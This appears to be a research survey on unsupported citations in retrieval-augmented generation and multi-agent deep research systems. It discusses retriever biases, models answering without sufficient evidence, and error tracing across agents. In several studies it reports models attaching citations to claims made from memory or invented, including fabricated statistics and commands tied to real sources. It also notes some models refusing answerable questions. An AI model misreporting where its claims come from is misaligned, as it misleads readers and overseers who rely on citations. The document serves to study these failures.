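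Generators often answer even when the documents lack the needed fact. Chen and colleagues gave 12 open models 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 with insufficient evidence, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered an average of 63.6% of the questions with insufficient evidence, with a range of 40.0% to 99.3%. The table shows half of the models.

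| Model | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

A low figure in the first column partly reflects general caution, because the models that answered least often also refused many questions they could have answered. The test covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the rates may not apply to those systems.

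**The RINSE scorer.** Chen and colleagues built a program called RINSE to detect insufficient evidence before generation, with one component for each way evidence falls short. One component splits the question into short overlapping pieces and checks whether some passage matches each piece. Another uses a question-answering model to compare the best answer it can find in any passage with the option "no answer". The last passes the question and the five best passages through a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and measures how closely its internal state resembles the states that sufficient evidence produced in training. RINSE adds the three results with equal weight:

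score = Σ (*h* − *c*(*n*) − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *h* is a component's raw score and *c*(*n*) corrects it for the number of passages, *n*. The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* put the three components on the same scale.

Averaged over six datasets, RINSE had a pairwise accuracy of 0.837. The best earlier method scored 0.746, and GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model prompted directly to judge whether the evidence was enough, scored 0.784. Part of RINSE's lead over Luna may come from the output format, because Luna's yes-or-no answers tied on 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, while RINSE's graded scores rarely tie.

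RINSE also did worst on the hardest near misses, which were in SQuAD 2.0, where it scored 0.684 and Luna scored 0.799. On another dataset, IIRC, RINSE scored 0.926 and Luna 0.813, but their scores were almost equal among pairs with the same number of passages (0.773 and 0.774). On real search results, where one retriever had found all the supporting passages and another had not, RINSE scored 0.813 and Luna 0.800.

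RINSE's practical gain was modest. When Chen and colleagues used it to decide whether to call the 12 generators, the share of insufficient-evidence questions that received an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of answerable questions that received one also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE's main advantage is that it runs locally and quickly, taking a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question.

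### Which biases favour topic over evidence

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested what raises a passage's score. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. For each test, they built 250 pairs of documents, and the two documents in each pair differed in one feature.

| Feature | Document that retrievers tended to favour | Document it competed with |
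|---|---|---|
| Answer | Has a sentence with the answer | Has a sentence on the same subject without the answer |
| Length | Only the answer sentence | The answer sentence and the rest of the article |
| Position | Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end |
| Wording | Same form of the name as in the question | Another form of the name |
| Repetition | Answer sentence and two more that name the subject | Answer sentence and two that do not |

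Most of the retrievers scored the document with the answer higher, but Contriever, which is trained without labelled questions, did not. Short length, early answers and matching names often raised a document's score more consistently than the presence of the answer did.

Repetition gives the most direct evidence that retrievers favour topic over support, because the extra sentences name the subject without supporting the claim. The tests of length, position and wording are less direct, since both documents in each pair contained the answer. Those preferences can lead a retriever to the wrong passage when the one that lacks the fact is shorter and more literal. For example, a photo caption that begins "The Tarrow Bridge" could outrank a long transport report that calls the bridge "the river crossing" and gives the traffic figure on its last page.

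Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases. In one pair of documents, for the question of who publishes the game "Assassin's Creed Unity", the first repeated the title and stated that the game had received mixed reviews. The second named the publisher, Ubisoft, but among sentences about a town in Nigeria. All eight retrievers scored the document without the answer higher in more than 90% of pairs. The best, ReasonIR-8B, scored the document with the answer higher in 8.0% of pairs, and Contriever did so in 0.4%.

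This test is extreme, because few real pages surround a fact with unrelated text, and there is some reason to rank such a page lower. Still, GPT-4o could use the evidence. It answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document with the answer, but did about as badly with the other document as with no document.

Retrievers can also miss negation, even though a single word can reverse what a passage supports. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) pairs documents that differ only by a negation, such as one about a locked box and one about an unlocked box. Each document has its own question, and a retriever passes only if it ranks the right document first for both. A retriever that ignores the negation tends to rank the same document first both times, which gets one question right but fails the pair. It can therefore score well below the 25% expected from random ranking.

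van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. DPR passed 6.5% of pairs, and OpenAI's larger embedding model passed 22.6%. The best single-vector retriever, GritLM-7B, reached 39.0%. Cross-encoders, which read the question and the document together, reached up to 65.2%, and a language model that reordered the documents (o3-mini) reached 77.3%. These slower models usually reorder a short list that a faster retriever has already produced, so they can't recover a passage that the first search missed.

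Keyword search is not a simple remedy. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a biomedical system that uses it to find contradicting evidence, because exact matching can catch phrases such as "no evidence of". But the system also needs rules for 23 negation patterns. On NevIR, a plain keyword method passed only 2.0% of pairs.

Training a retriever on negation improves its handling of negation but can weaken ordinary search. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained a single-vector retriever on the negation benchmark NevIR, its score there rose from 11.1% to about 50%, but its score for ordinary search on MS MARCO fell to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping training at a point that balanced both tasks kept the search score at 0.20, with almost no loss on negation. Of the model types tested, only the cross-encoder also improved on a different negation test.

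### Would better retrieval solve the problem?

A better retriever can help when no supporting passage reached the generator. If one did and the generator cited another, the fault lies in selection. Choi and colleagues separate the two with a simple identity for their citation search:

accuracy = share of cases where the search finds the target × share of those where the model selects it

An accuracy of 60% could mean that the search finds the target every time and the model selects it 60% of the time, or that the search finds it 60% of the time and the model then always selects it. Only the second system needs a better search. Most audits of deployed systems do not record how many errors come from the search and how many from the model. Seo and colleagues found differences between companies, but these cannot be attributed to either part because each company supplies both.

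*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) reports an audit of a RAG product at Amazon. Human auditors took the facts that the cited documents did not support and checked whether any other retrieved document contained them. The share found in another document was 66.6%, 76.2%, 80.6% and 90.8% for the four models, so most of the failures were wrong choices among the retrieved documents. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues saw the same error in public search engines.

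By these figures, retrieving the missing documents could have fixed at most 9% to 33% of the unsupported facts, depending on the model. The true share is probably lower because the model may have invented some facts that no document supports. The evaluation used 50 questions in one product, so the split could differ on the open web, where the right page is harder to find.

Retrieval and selection also affect each other. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (Hsia, Lipton and Singh, 2026) studied questions for which the search results contained both the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. For a question about the original Broadway production of "Wicked", for example, more of the retrieved pages mention Ariana Grande, from the film, than Kristin Chenoweth, from the stage. The model chose the wrong answer more often when Hsia and colleagues increased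 the share of passages that favoured it and kept the question, candidate answers and neutral passages the same. A retriever that returned fewer near misses might therefore also prevent some selection failures, beyond the 9% to 33%.

Evidence can also be lost after retrieval, because some systems condense the retrieved passages before passing them to the generator. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small model to do this and tested it only on questions whose retrieved passages contained the answer. The condensed text kept the answer for 70.8% of Natural Questions and 60.6% of HotpotQA questions. These figures rose to 75.2% and 67.7% when the model reasoned about the passages first.

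Other systems show the model a list of search results and let it choose which pages to open. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this with facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, GPT-5.6 Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Chriss had been replaced five months earlier. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches.

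Walters and colleagues then gave seven model configurations the same fixed lists of results, each including the correct page. When a model read only the short extracts in the list, 6.4% of its answers had a citation that contradicted the answer, compared with 2.3% when it cited a page it had opened. This comparison does not show that reading the page caused the difference, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others.

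A more controlled test put the correct page into the prompt for 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma 4 31B had accepted 14 of the 50 claims when it had to find the page itself, but accepted none when the page was in the prompt. Gpt-oss-20b went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8b, the smallest of the three, still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16 of 49.

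## Why language models attach sources that do not support what they write

The Amazon audit showed that a generator can cite the wrong source even when the retriever has supplied the right one. Generators produce unsupported citations when they answer without enough evidence, add details from memory, merge facts from several passages under one citation, overstate what a source says, or choose a source because its words match the sentence.

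### Answering when the evidence is insufficient

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One retrieved text explains the error and lists common causes, such as a mistyped address, but does not name a laboratory. If the generator names one anyway and has to cite a source, it will cite a text that does not support the answer.

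*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured what models do in this situation. It defines a question and a set of passages as having sufficient context if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the passages. Applying this test requires only the question and the passages, whereas the "according to" test requires a finished statement.

People labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by whether the passage contained enough information to answer the question. Many of the passages contained closely related but insufficient information. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched these labels 93% of the time when given one worked example and instructions to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, answer each one, and then give a verdict. Joren and colleagues used this automatic rater to label larger datasets.

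People judged the passages insufficient for 52 of the 115 questions. The table shows what five models did with those questions, and how often they were wrong on the other 63.

| Model | Wrong, insufficient passages | Correct, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages | Wrong, sufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 3.2% |
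| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 12.7% |

Joren and colleagues scored the answers, not the citations, but if the passages together do not establish an answer, a citation to any of them will usually fail to support it, whether or not the answer is correct. The main exception is when passages contradict each other, because they count as insufficient even though one of them may support the answer. The models they tested all date from 2024, but the later test of twelve open models found the same problem.

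Adding documents can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The abstract of the 2025 conference version of *Sufficient Context* also reports that larger models do well when the context is sufficient, but when it is not, they often give wrong answers instead of declining.

Rashtchian and Juan report a much sharper change for Gemma, the smallest of the four main models in the study. It answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. These figures do not apply to the other three models, Gemini, GPT and Claude.

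The paper does not name the dataset, but the percentages fit Musique, whose questions require several facts. The automatic rater found the passages insufficient for 277 of its 500 questions. The higher percentage matches 183 of those 277, and the lower one matches 51 of all 500. The two percentages therefore cover different sets of questions, and the 277 may be harder than the rest. But even if all 51 wrong answers fell among the 277, Gemma's error rate on them without documents would have been only 18.4%, so the insufficient documents still made wrong answers more than three times as common.

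Training may be part of why models answer too readily. Joren and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 Musique examples to give an answer every time, even when the passages lacked enough information. Its share of correct answers rose from 19.6% to 29.2%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 39.4% because it declined less often. When they changed the training answer to "I don't know" for a fifth of the examples, all with insufficient passages, the model still answered 36.2% of questions wrongly.

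### Adding detail from memory

Joren and colleagues' data includes a question about which role an actress from the film "Claudine's Return" played in the television series "Married... with Children". The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model can supply the role from its training data and cite the cast list, in which case the answer may be correct but the citation does not support it.

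In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tried to measure how often models rely on memory in this way. They picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

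In one case, researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in passages given to Qwen2.5-7B. The model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. In another case, they changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967, and the model answered 1967.

Abbas and colleagues tested six open models on 800 questions each from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. They excluded answers that gave neither number and most answers that gave both.

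| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% (12 of 27) | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% (36 of 38) | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% (35 of 35) | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% (50 of 56) | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% (66 of 70) | 98% |

The four larger models cited sources for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages, so a reader can't tell from the presence of a citation where the claim came from. The share of claims from memory was higher in the largest Qwen models than in the smallest, but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice its size.

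The rates depend heavily on the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. When the date is absurd, the model may have processed the passage and rejected the date as implausible, rather than ignored the passage. The rate for the same model was also higher, at 18.7% instead of 8.2%, when Abbas and colleagues first ran the test and left the original year in passage titles.

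Qwen2.5-14B sometimes repeated a false date from altered passages and then questioned it. When the passages were changed to say that the last season of "Jersey Shore" aired in 2029, the model gave that year, cited two passages and added that the source could be wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted 140 such answers as coming from the passages. If they were excluded, 20.0% of the model's answers would count as coming from memory.

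Models relied on memory more often when they could already produce the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any documents for 220 claims, and 13.2% of those came from memory in the test, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims for which it could not. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages gave some indication of which claims came from memory. But even when this method worked best, fewer than half of the claims it flagged came from memory, so a system could not use it to label claims reliably.

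Newer commercial models do not always adopt the claims in the documents either. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions that each model had answered correctly without documents and edited one statement in the evidence to support a wrong answer. When told to give the documents priority even if they seemed mistaken, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer for about 20% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. When allowed to rely on prior knowledge, it switched for about 8%. The other answers did not necessarily come from memory, because the unedited evidence may still have supported the original answer.

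### Merging facts from several passages

When a claim needs two passages and the generator cites only one, the citation is incomplete, as in the example about the director of "Parasite". The generator can also infer a claim from facts that do not establish it. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the only evidence is that Bob's mother was born in New York, which does not show where Bob was born. If the generator writes that Bob was born in New York, the error is easy to miss because the source mentions both Bob and the city.

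van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, report how rarely one model cited a complete set of sources. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. Its answer contained the correct text 55% of the time, but it cited all the required documents and no others only 0.1% of the time. That second figure is probably too low, because the scorer did not recognise references such as "from Document 1". It also does not show how many of the failures were incomplete citations and how many were missing ones.

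Merging may also help to explain why support fell as models made more searches in Onweller and colleagues' test.

### Strengthening or generalising what a source says

A generator can state a claim with more certainty than its source does. For example, a council notice may say that the Tarrow Bridge may close for repairs in 2027, while the generator writes "The Tarrow Bridge will close in 2027." A generator can also make a claim more specific than its source. Joren and colleagues give the example of a passage that says Ali lives in Paris, which does not establish that Ali lives in France, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

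The form of the question may encourage models to drop a source's qualifications. Someone who asks when the bridge will close wants a date, and the most direct answer gives one without qualification. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments on sufficient context and on memory do not test it. Joren and colleagues count inconclusive evidence as insufficient, so some of the wrong answers in their study may be overstatements. However, their two labels do not distinguish sources that give a qualified answer from sources that omit the fact.

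Models may also misread their sources. In AttributionBench, GPT-3.5 took "fell out of favour" to mean "became a traitor" when checking a sentence against its source. A model could make the same mistake when writing a sentence.

### Choosing a citation by surface match

A system that writes first and looks for sources afterwards post-rationalises by design. Wallat and colleagues asked whether a model also post-rationalises when it has the documents from the start and writes the citations itself.

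Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They reran the model and counted how often it cited the altered document. The added phrase gives no information about penguins, so the model has no good reason to cite that document.

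Command R+ was much more likely to give an unwarranted citation to a document on the right subject. After the phrase was added, the model cited 12% of documents from unrelated questions, 57% of documents it had marked as relevant but not cited before, and 55% of documents it had previously cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited in a test built to provoke the error, so it does not measure how many ordinary citations the model adds after the fact.

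### The missing control and the search agents

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control in September 2026. A model might cite the altered passage even without the added words, so they subtracted that possibility:

effect of the added words = P(cites the passage, words added) − P(cites the passage, words not added)

For a passage that the model retrieved but did not cite, the second term is zero because removing the words restores the original input, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. For a passage from an unrelated question, the control rate was 0.2%.

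Without the control, the added words would have seemed to have a much larger effect on passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cited all 69 such passages somewhere in its answer before Khan and Bhuyan added the words, and 58 of them afterward. When they counted only citations for the sentence that the words came from, 9 of the 69 passages gained a citation.

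They also examined whether training a model to search affects the problem. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that their developers trained with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding final answers that matched the correct ones. The table gives the share of claims for which each model moved its citation to a retrieved passage it had not cited before.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
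|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

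This result fits the rewards, because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage loses no reward. But Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and turned off searching, so the agents were not working as they had been trained to. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, and the questions it did answer may have been easier to cite sources for.

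The rates for Qwen are far below the 57% for Command R+. Part of the gap may arise because Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time. Even if the other cases were included and none of them qualified, the 57% would fall only to 36–40%, so the models or their citation methods probably differ as well.

Both tests can also be read more charitably. Qwen was instructed to use only the passages, and the altered passage contained some of the words in its answer, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instructions. The added words also always came at the end of the passage, where the model may give text more weight. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often either explanation applied.

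### Inside one model

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. They asked the model each question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. After the model had written its answer, they measured how strongly it favoured an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence. The effect of copying a value into the run with the unrelated document is:

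share restored = (patched − unrelated) ÷ (supporting − unrelated)

Each term is the preference for the bracket over the full stop. A result of 1 means the copied value fully restored the preference to cite, and 0 means it had no effect.

The strongest early signal came from a repeated name. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model's first layers marked the second occurrence as a match. The question's text was the same in both runs, but changing the model's internal value for that one word could restore or break the citation. Many components in later layers then contributed to the decision. Disabling one of them could remove more than 60% of the preference to cite, but restoring one typically recovered only 10–30%.

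Van Dort and Heuss changed the strength of these components and confirmed that they affect citations. Increasing it by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations.

The values at the answer (such as "Kampala") were not among the most important for the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing can happen in parallel with answering and rely on shallow cues such as matching names. This inference is reasonable, but they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not show that the two processes are separate.

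The experiment also used unrelated documents about other subjects, but none that were relevant and still failed to support the claim, which is the comparison that matters most for this kind of citation. A document containing a sentence such as "Uganda became independent in 1962" would have shown whether a matching name is enough to trigger a citation when the document does not give the capital.

### Whether unused sources support claims less often

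These studies test whether a model used its source, but an unused source can still support the claim, as the museum page supports the Tarrow Bridge's opening date. None of the four studies shows that citations added after a claim is written are less likely to support it, although the model may settle for a passage that only looks right. Wallat and colleagues, and Khan and Bhuyan, show that a few matching words can move a citation to a passage that does not support the claim, but they do not compare support rates for ordinary citations. Van Dort and Heuss studied when the model cites, but not how often its sources support claims it wrote from memory.

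Abbas and colleagues come closest. When the four larger models took a claim from the passages and cited a source for it, the cited passage contained the number 85.7–99.5% of the time. There is no comparable figure for claims from memory, because the edit had removed the original number from every passage and no citation could support those claims. The same citations might have supported them in the unedited passages.

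Abbas and colleagues also argue that checking for support cannot reveal where a claim came from, because a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is true when such a passage exists, but their test is flawed because the edited passages they gave to NLI models contradicted the claims from memory. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, but for Qwen2.5-7B, checking against the cited passage distinguished between claims from memory and claims from the passage with an AUROC of only 0.53, close to chance. This result is better evidence that these NLI models fail to detect changed numbers than that checking for support cannot work.

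A direct test would use the edited passages only to identify which claims come from memory. Researchers would then return to the answers the model wrote from the unedited passages and compare how often the citations supported those claims with how often they supported the rest.

Even that test would miss details that the model adds from memory and no retrieved passage contains, because the method requires a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. The omission matters because their citations are certain to fail.

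## How support is lost when several agents write a report

The models in those experiments read the retrieved passages directly. In a deep research agent, the model that writes the report often works from another model's notes, so it may never see the wording of the original page.

### One fact passing through the chain

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A searcher finds web pages and summarizes them. A researcher combines the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report.

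Suppose someone asks such a system whether the Tarrow Bridge needs replacing. The table follows one traffic figure from a county survey to the finished report.

| Stage | Text | Source attached | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey page | During the August tunnel closure, about 40,000 vehicles a day crossed the Tarrow Bridge. | – | – |
| Searcher's summary | About 40,000 vehicles a day crossed the bridge during the August tunnel closure. | Survey | Nothing |
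| Researcher's notes | The bridge carries about 40,000 vehicles a day. Its engineers designed it for 15,000. | Survey for the first sentence, engineers' report for the second | The tunnel closure |
| Final report | The bridge carries more than twice the traffic that its engineers planned for. | Survey | The engineers' report |

The link leads to a real survey of traffic on the right bridge, but the survey doesn't give the design figure, and its figure of 40,000 applies to an unusual month. Someone who compared the report with the notes would notice the missing citation but not the missing qualifier, because the qualifier was already missing from the notes.

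### Testing each agent against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, describes a way to find the agent that introduced an error. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, compares each sentence an agent wrote with the material that the agent received. The method assumes that this material is correct, so an agent is not at fault for repeating an earlier agent's error. The test has five steps:

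1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. The judge identifies which citations belong to each passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
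5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise, the sentence passes.

In the bridge example, the researcher's first sentence is a hallucination because the searcher's summary limited the figure to the tunnel closure. The orchestrator's sentence follows from the notes but has insufficient citations.

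Here, a sentence counts as a hallucination if the agent's inputs do not support it, even if the sentence is true and the cited page supports it. In one report, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety and added points that were missing from its inputs. The cited page discussed some of these points, so they may have come from the model's training data.

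The test for snippets, which are extracts copied from a page, is simpler. The judge checks only whether the page supports the snippet, to catch text that misleads out of context. Copied text should usually pass, so a low error rate for snippets is partly due to the easier test.

To trace errors in a finished report, the researchers first check each sentence against the full text of the pages it cites. If a sentence fails, they run the five-step test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes, they test the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and continue backward until an agent fails or they reach an original page.

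### Which agents made the errors

The study covers the three open-source systems that ranked highest on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit. The researchers ran each system on 20 tasks from that benchmark and tested up to ten sentences per agent on each task. The table gives the share of tested items with a mistake, and the last row gives the citation recall of the final reports.

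| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% (several pages) | 0.9% (one page) | 14.9% (one page) |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

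Agents that condensed one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. Each AI-Q summary covers all the pages returned for a query, and 62.0% of the sentences in these summaries failed. The number of pages may not explain the difference, because AI-Q's summaries come from a commercial search service and MS-Agent's come from GPT-5 nano.

An agent's model may matter more than its place in the chain. AI-Q uses a small open model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as its researcher and GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator. Hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes and 31% of the orchestrator's. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b in every role, and hallucinations were the main type of mistake at every stage. Confirming this explanation would require running one system with the same model in every role and then changing the model.

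AI-Q's orchestrator had a much lower mistake rate than its researcher, yet it introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, or about 200 of 236. The researcher introduced 35 and the searcher one. The researcher's mistake rate of 70.8% can't be compared directly with the 84.7% because it is a share of the sentences in the researcher's notes, many of which may never reach a report.

The orchestrator's mistake rate is consistent with this. Recall was 58.7%, so 41.3% of the report sentences that needed support lacked it. If the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of those failures, it would have made a mistake in about 35% of its sentences, close to the 30.9% in the separate sample.

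The order of tracing also raises the orchestrator's share of the errors, because tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first agent that failed. For the bridge sentence, it would stop at the missing citation and never reach the researcher agent that dropped the tunnel closure. A perfect orchestrator would therefore remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors, because some of its sentences would still be based on faulty notes.

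About 30% of the orchestrator's 200 errors were hallucinations, and the other 70% concerned citations. The largest group, 48%, were sentences with no citation, which lower recall. Relevant citations that fail to support a claim come from the remaining half, where the orchestrator added something to its notes, relied on an uncited note or left out a source it needed.

The orchestrator can also pass on an error introduced at an earlier step. In one report, the search service's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases. None of the summarised pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator kept both the claim and the links.

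In another case, a researcher agent invented a procedure for resizing a computer cluster on Google's cloud on a schedule, including commands that do not appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator kept the citation but shortened the procedure to a vaguer sentence about "scheduled bounds", which made the invention harder to spot.

MS-Agent's recall is low partly because of how it writes references. Its agents cite internal notes by code, and some of those codes remained in the final report, where they mean nothing to a reader. Hallucinations made up only about 11% of its final errors, compared with 95% of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. Tracing attributed every TrajectoryKit error to the orchestrator, but the orchestrator failed 92.5% of the time, so few sentences were left to trace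 further back.

To check the automatic method, the researchers had two people classify each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, with a third settling disagreements. The two annotators agreed well (Cohen's κ of 0.71), and the method matched the final human label 76% of the time. With so few sentences, the true match rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. People and the method chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

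The annotator guidelines list only the orchestrator's inputs, so this check appears to cover only sentences in the final report. It does not show how accurate the judge is on researcher notes or search summaries, which have the highest mistake rates in AI-Q. The judge's instructions also require only that most of a sentence be supported, so a sentence that has lost just a qualifier could pass.

### Two small changes to AI-Q

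The researchers then tested two fixes separately. One added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The other replaced the researcher agent's notes with the raw snippets from the pages those notes cited. They ran both versions and the original on 50 tasks. The table gives the scores with standard errors. Report quality is DeepResearch Bench's own measure.

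| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Only cited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |

Each change raised recall by about five percentage points. The instruction raised precision by 3.4 points, and the snippets raised it by 6.5. Report quality barely changed. The recall gain could be partly chance, because it is only slightly larger than the standard errors and the paper does not report a test that compares the versions task by task. The original system's recall also differed by almost six points between the 20-task and 50-task sets.

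The new instruction mainly reduced missing citations. Sentences without a citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, while citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes therefore made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The researcher's share of final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, but its notes did not necessarily get worse, since its share would also rise if the orchestrator made fewer errors.

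### What the writer sees and what the search finds

Replacing notes with snippets changes the text the writing model receives but not the search results. In a July 2026 study, Chaganti varied that text and the search results separately, using a single 4-billion-parameter writing model that runs on a laptop.

The test has 63 questions, each based on the title and abstract of a research paper from 2025. The papers it cites, 17.7 on average, count as the right sources. All of them are in a collection of 1,062 documents, so if one is missing from the search results, the search failed to find it. Chaganti gave the model either the papers the search found or the right papers, and showed it between 400 and 1,500 characters of each. Chaganti then used an NLI model to check whether each cited paper supported the claim it was cited for.

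| Characters shown per paper | Found papers: claims supported | Found papers: right papers cited | Right papers: claims supported | Right papers: right papers cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 40.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 39.2% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 52.4% | 60.5% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 39.6% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

Showing the model more of each paper raised the share of supported claims, with most of the gain between 400 and 800 characters, but had almost no effect on which papers it cited. The search found 43.2% of the right papers, and the model cited 91–93% of those, or about 40% of all the right papers. More text could hardly raise this figure, because the model was already citing nearly every right paper it had. Even when Chaganti supplied all the right papers, the model left more than a third of them uncited, so a perfect search would not have solved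 the problem either.

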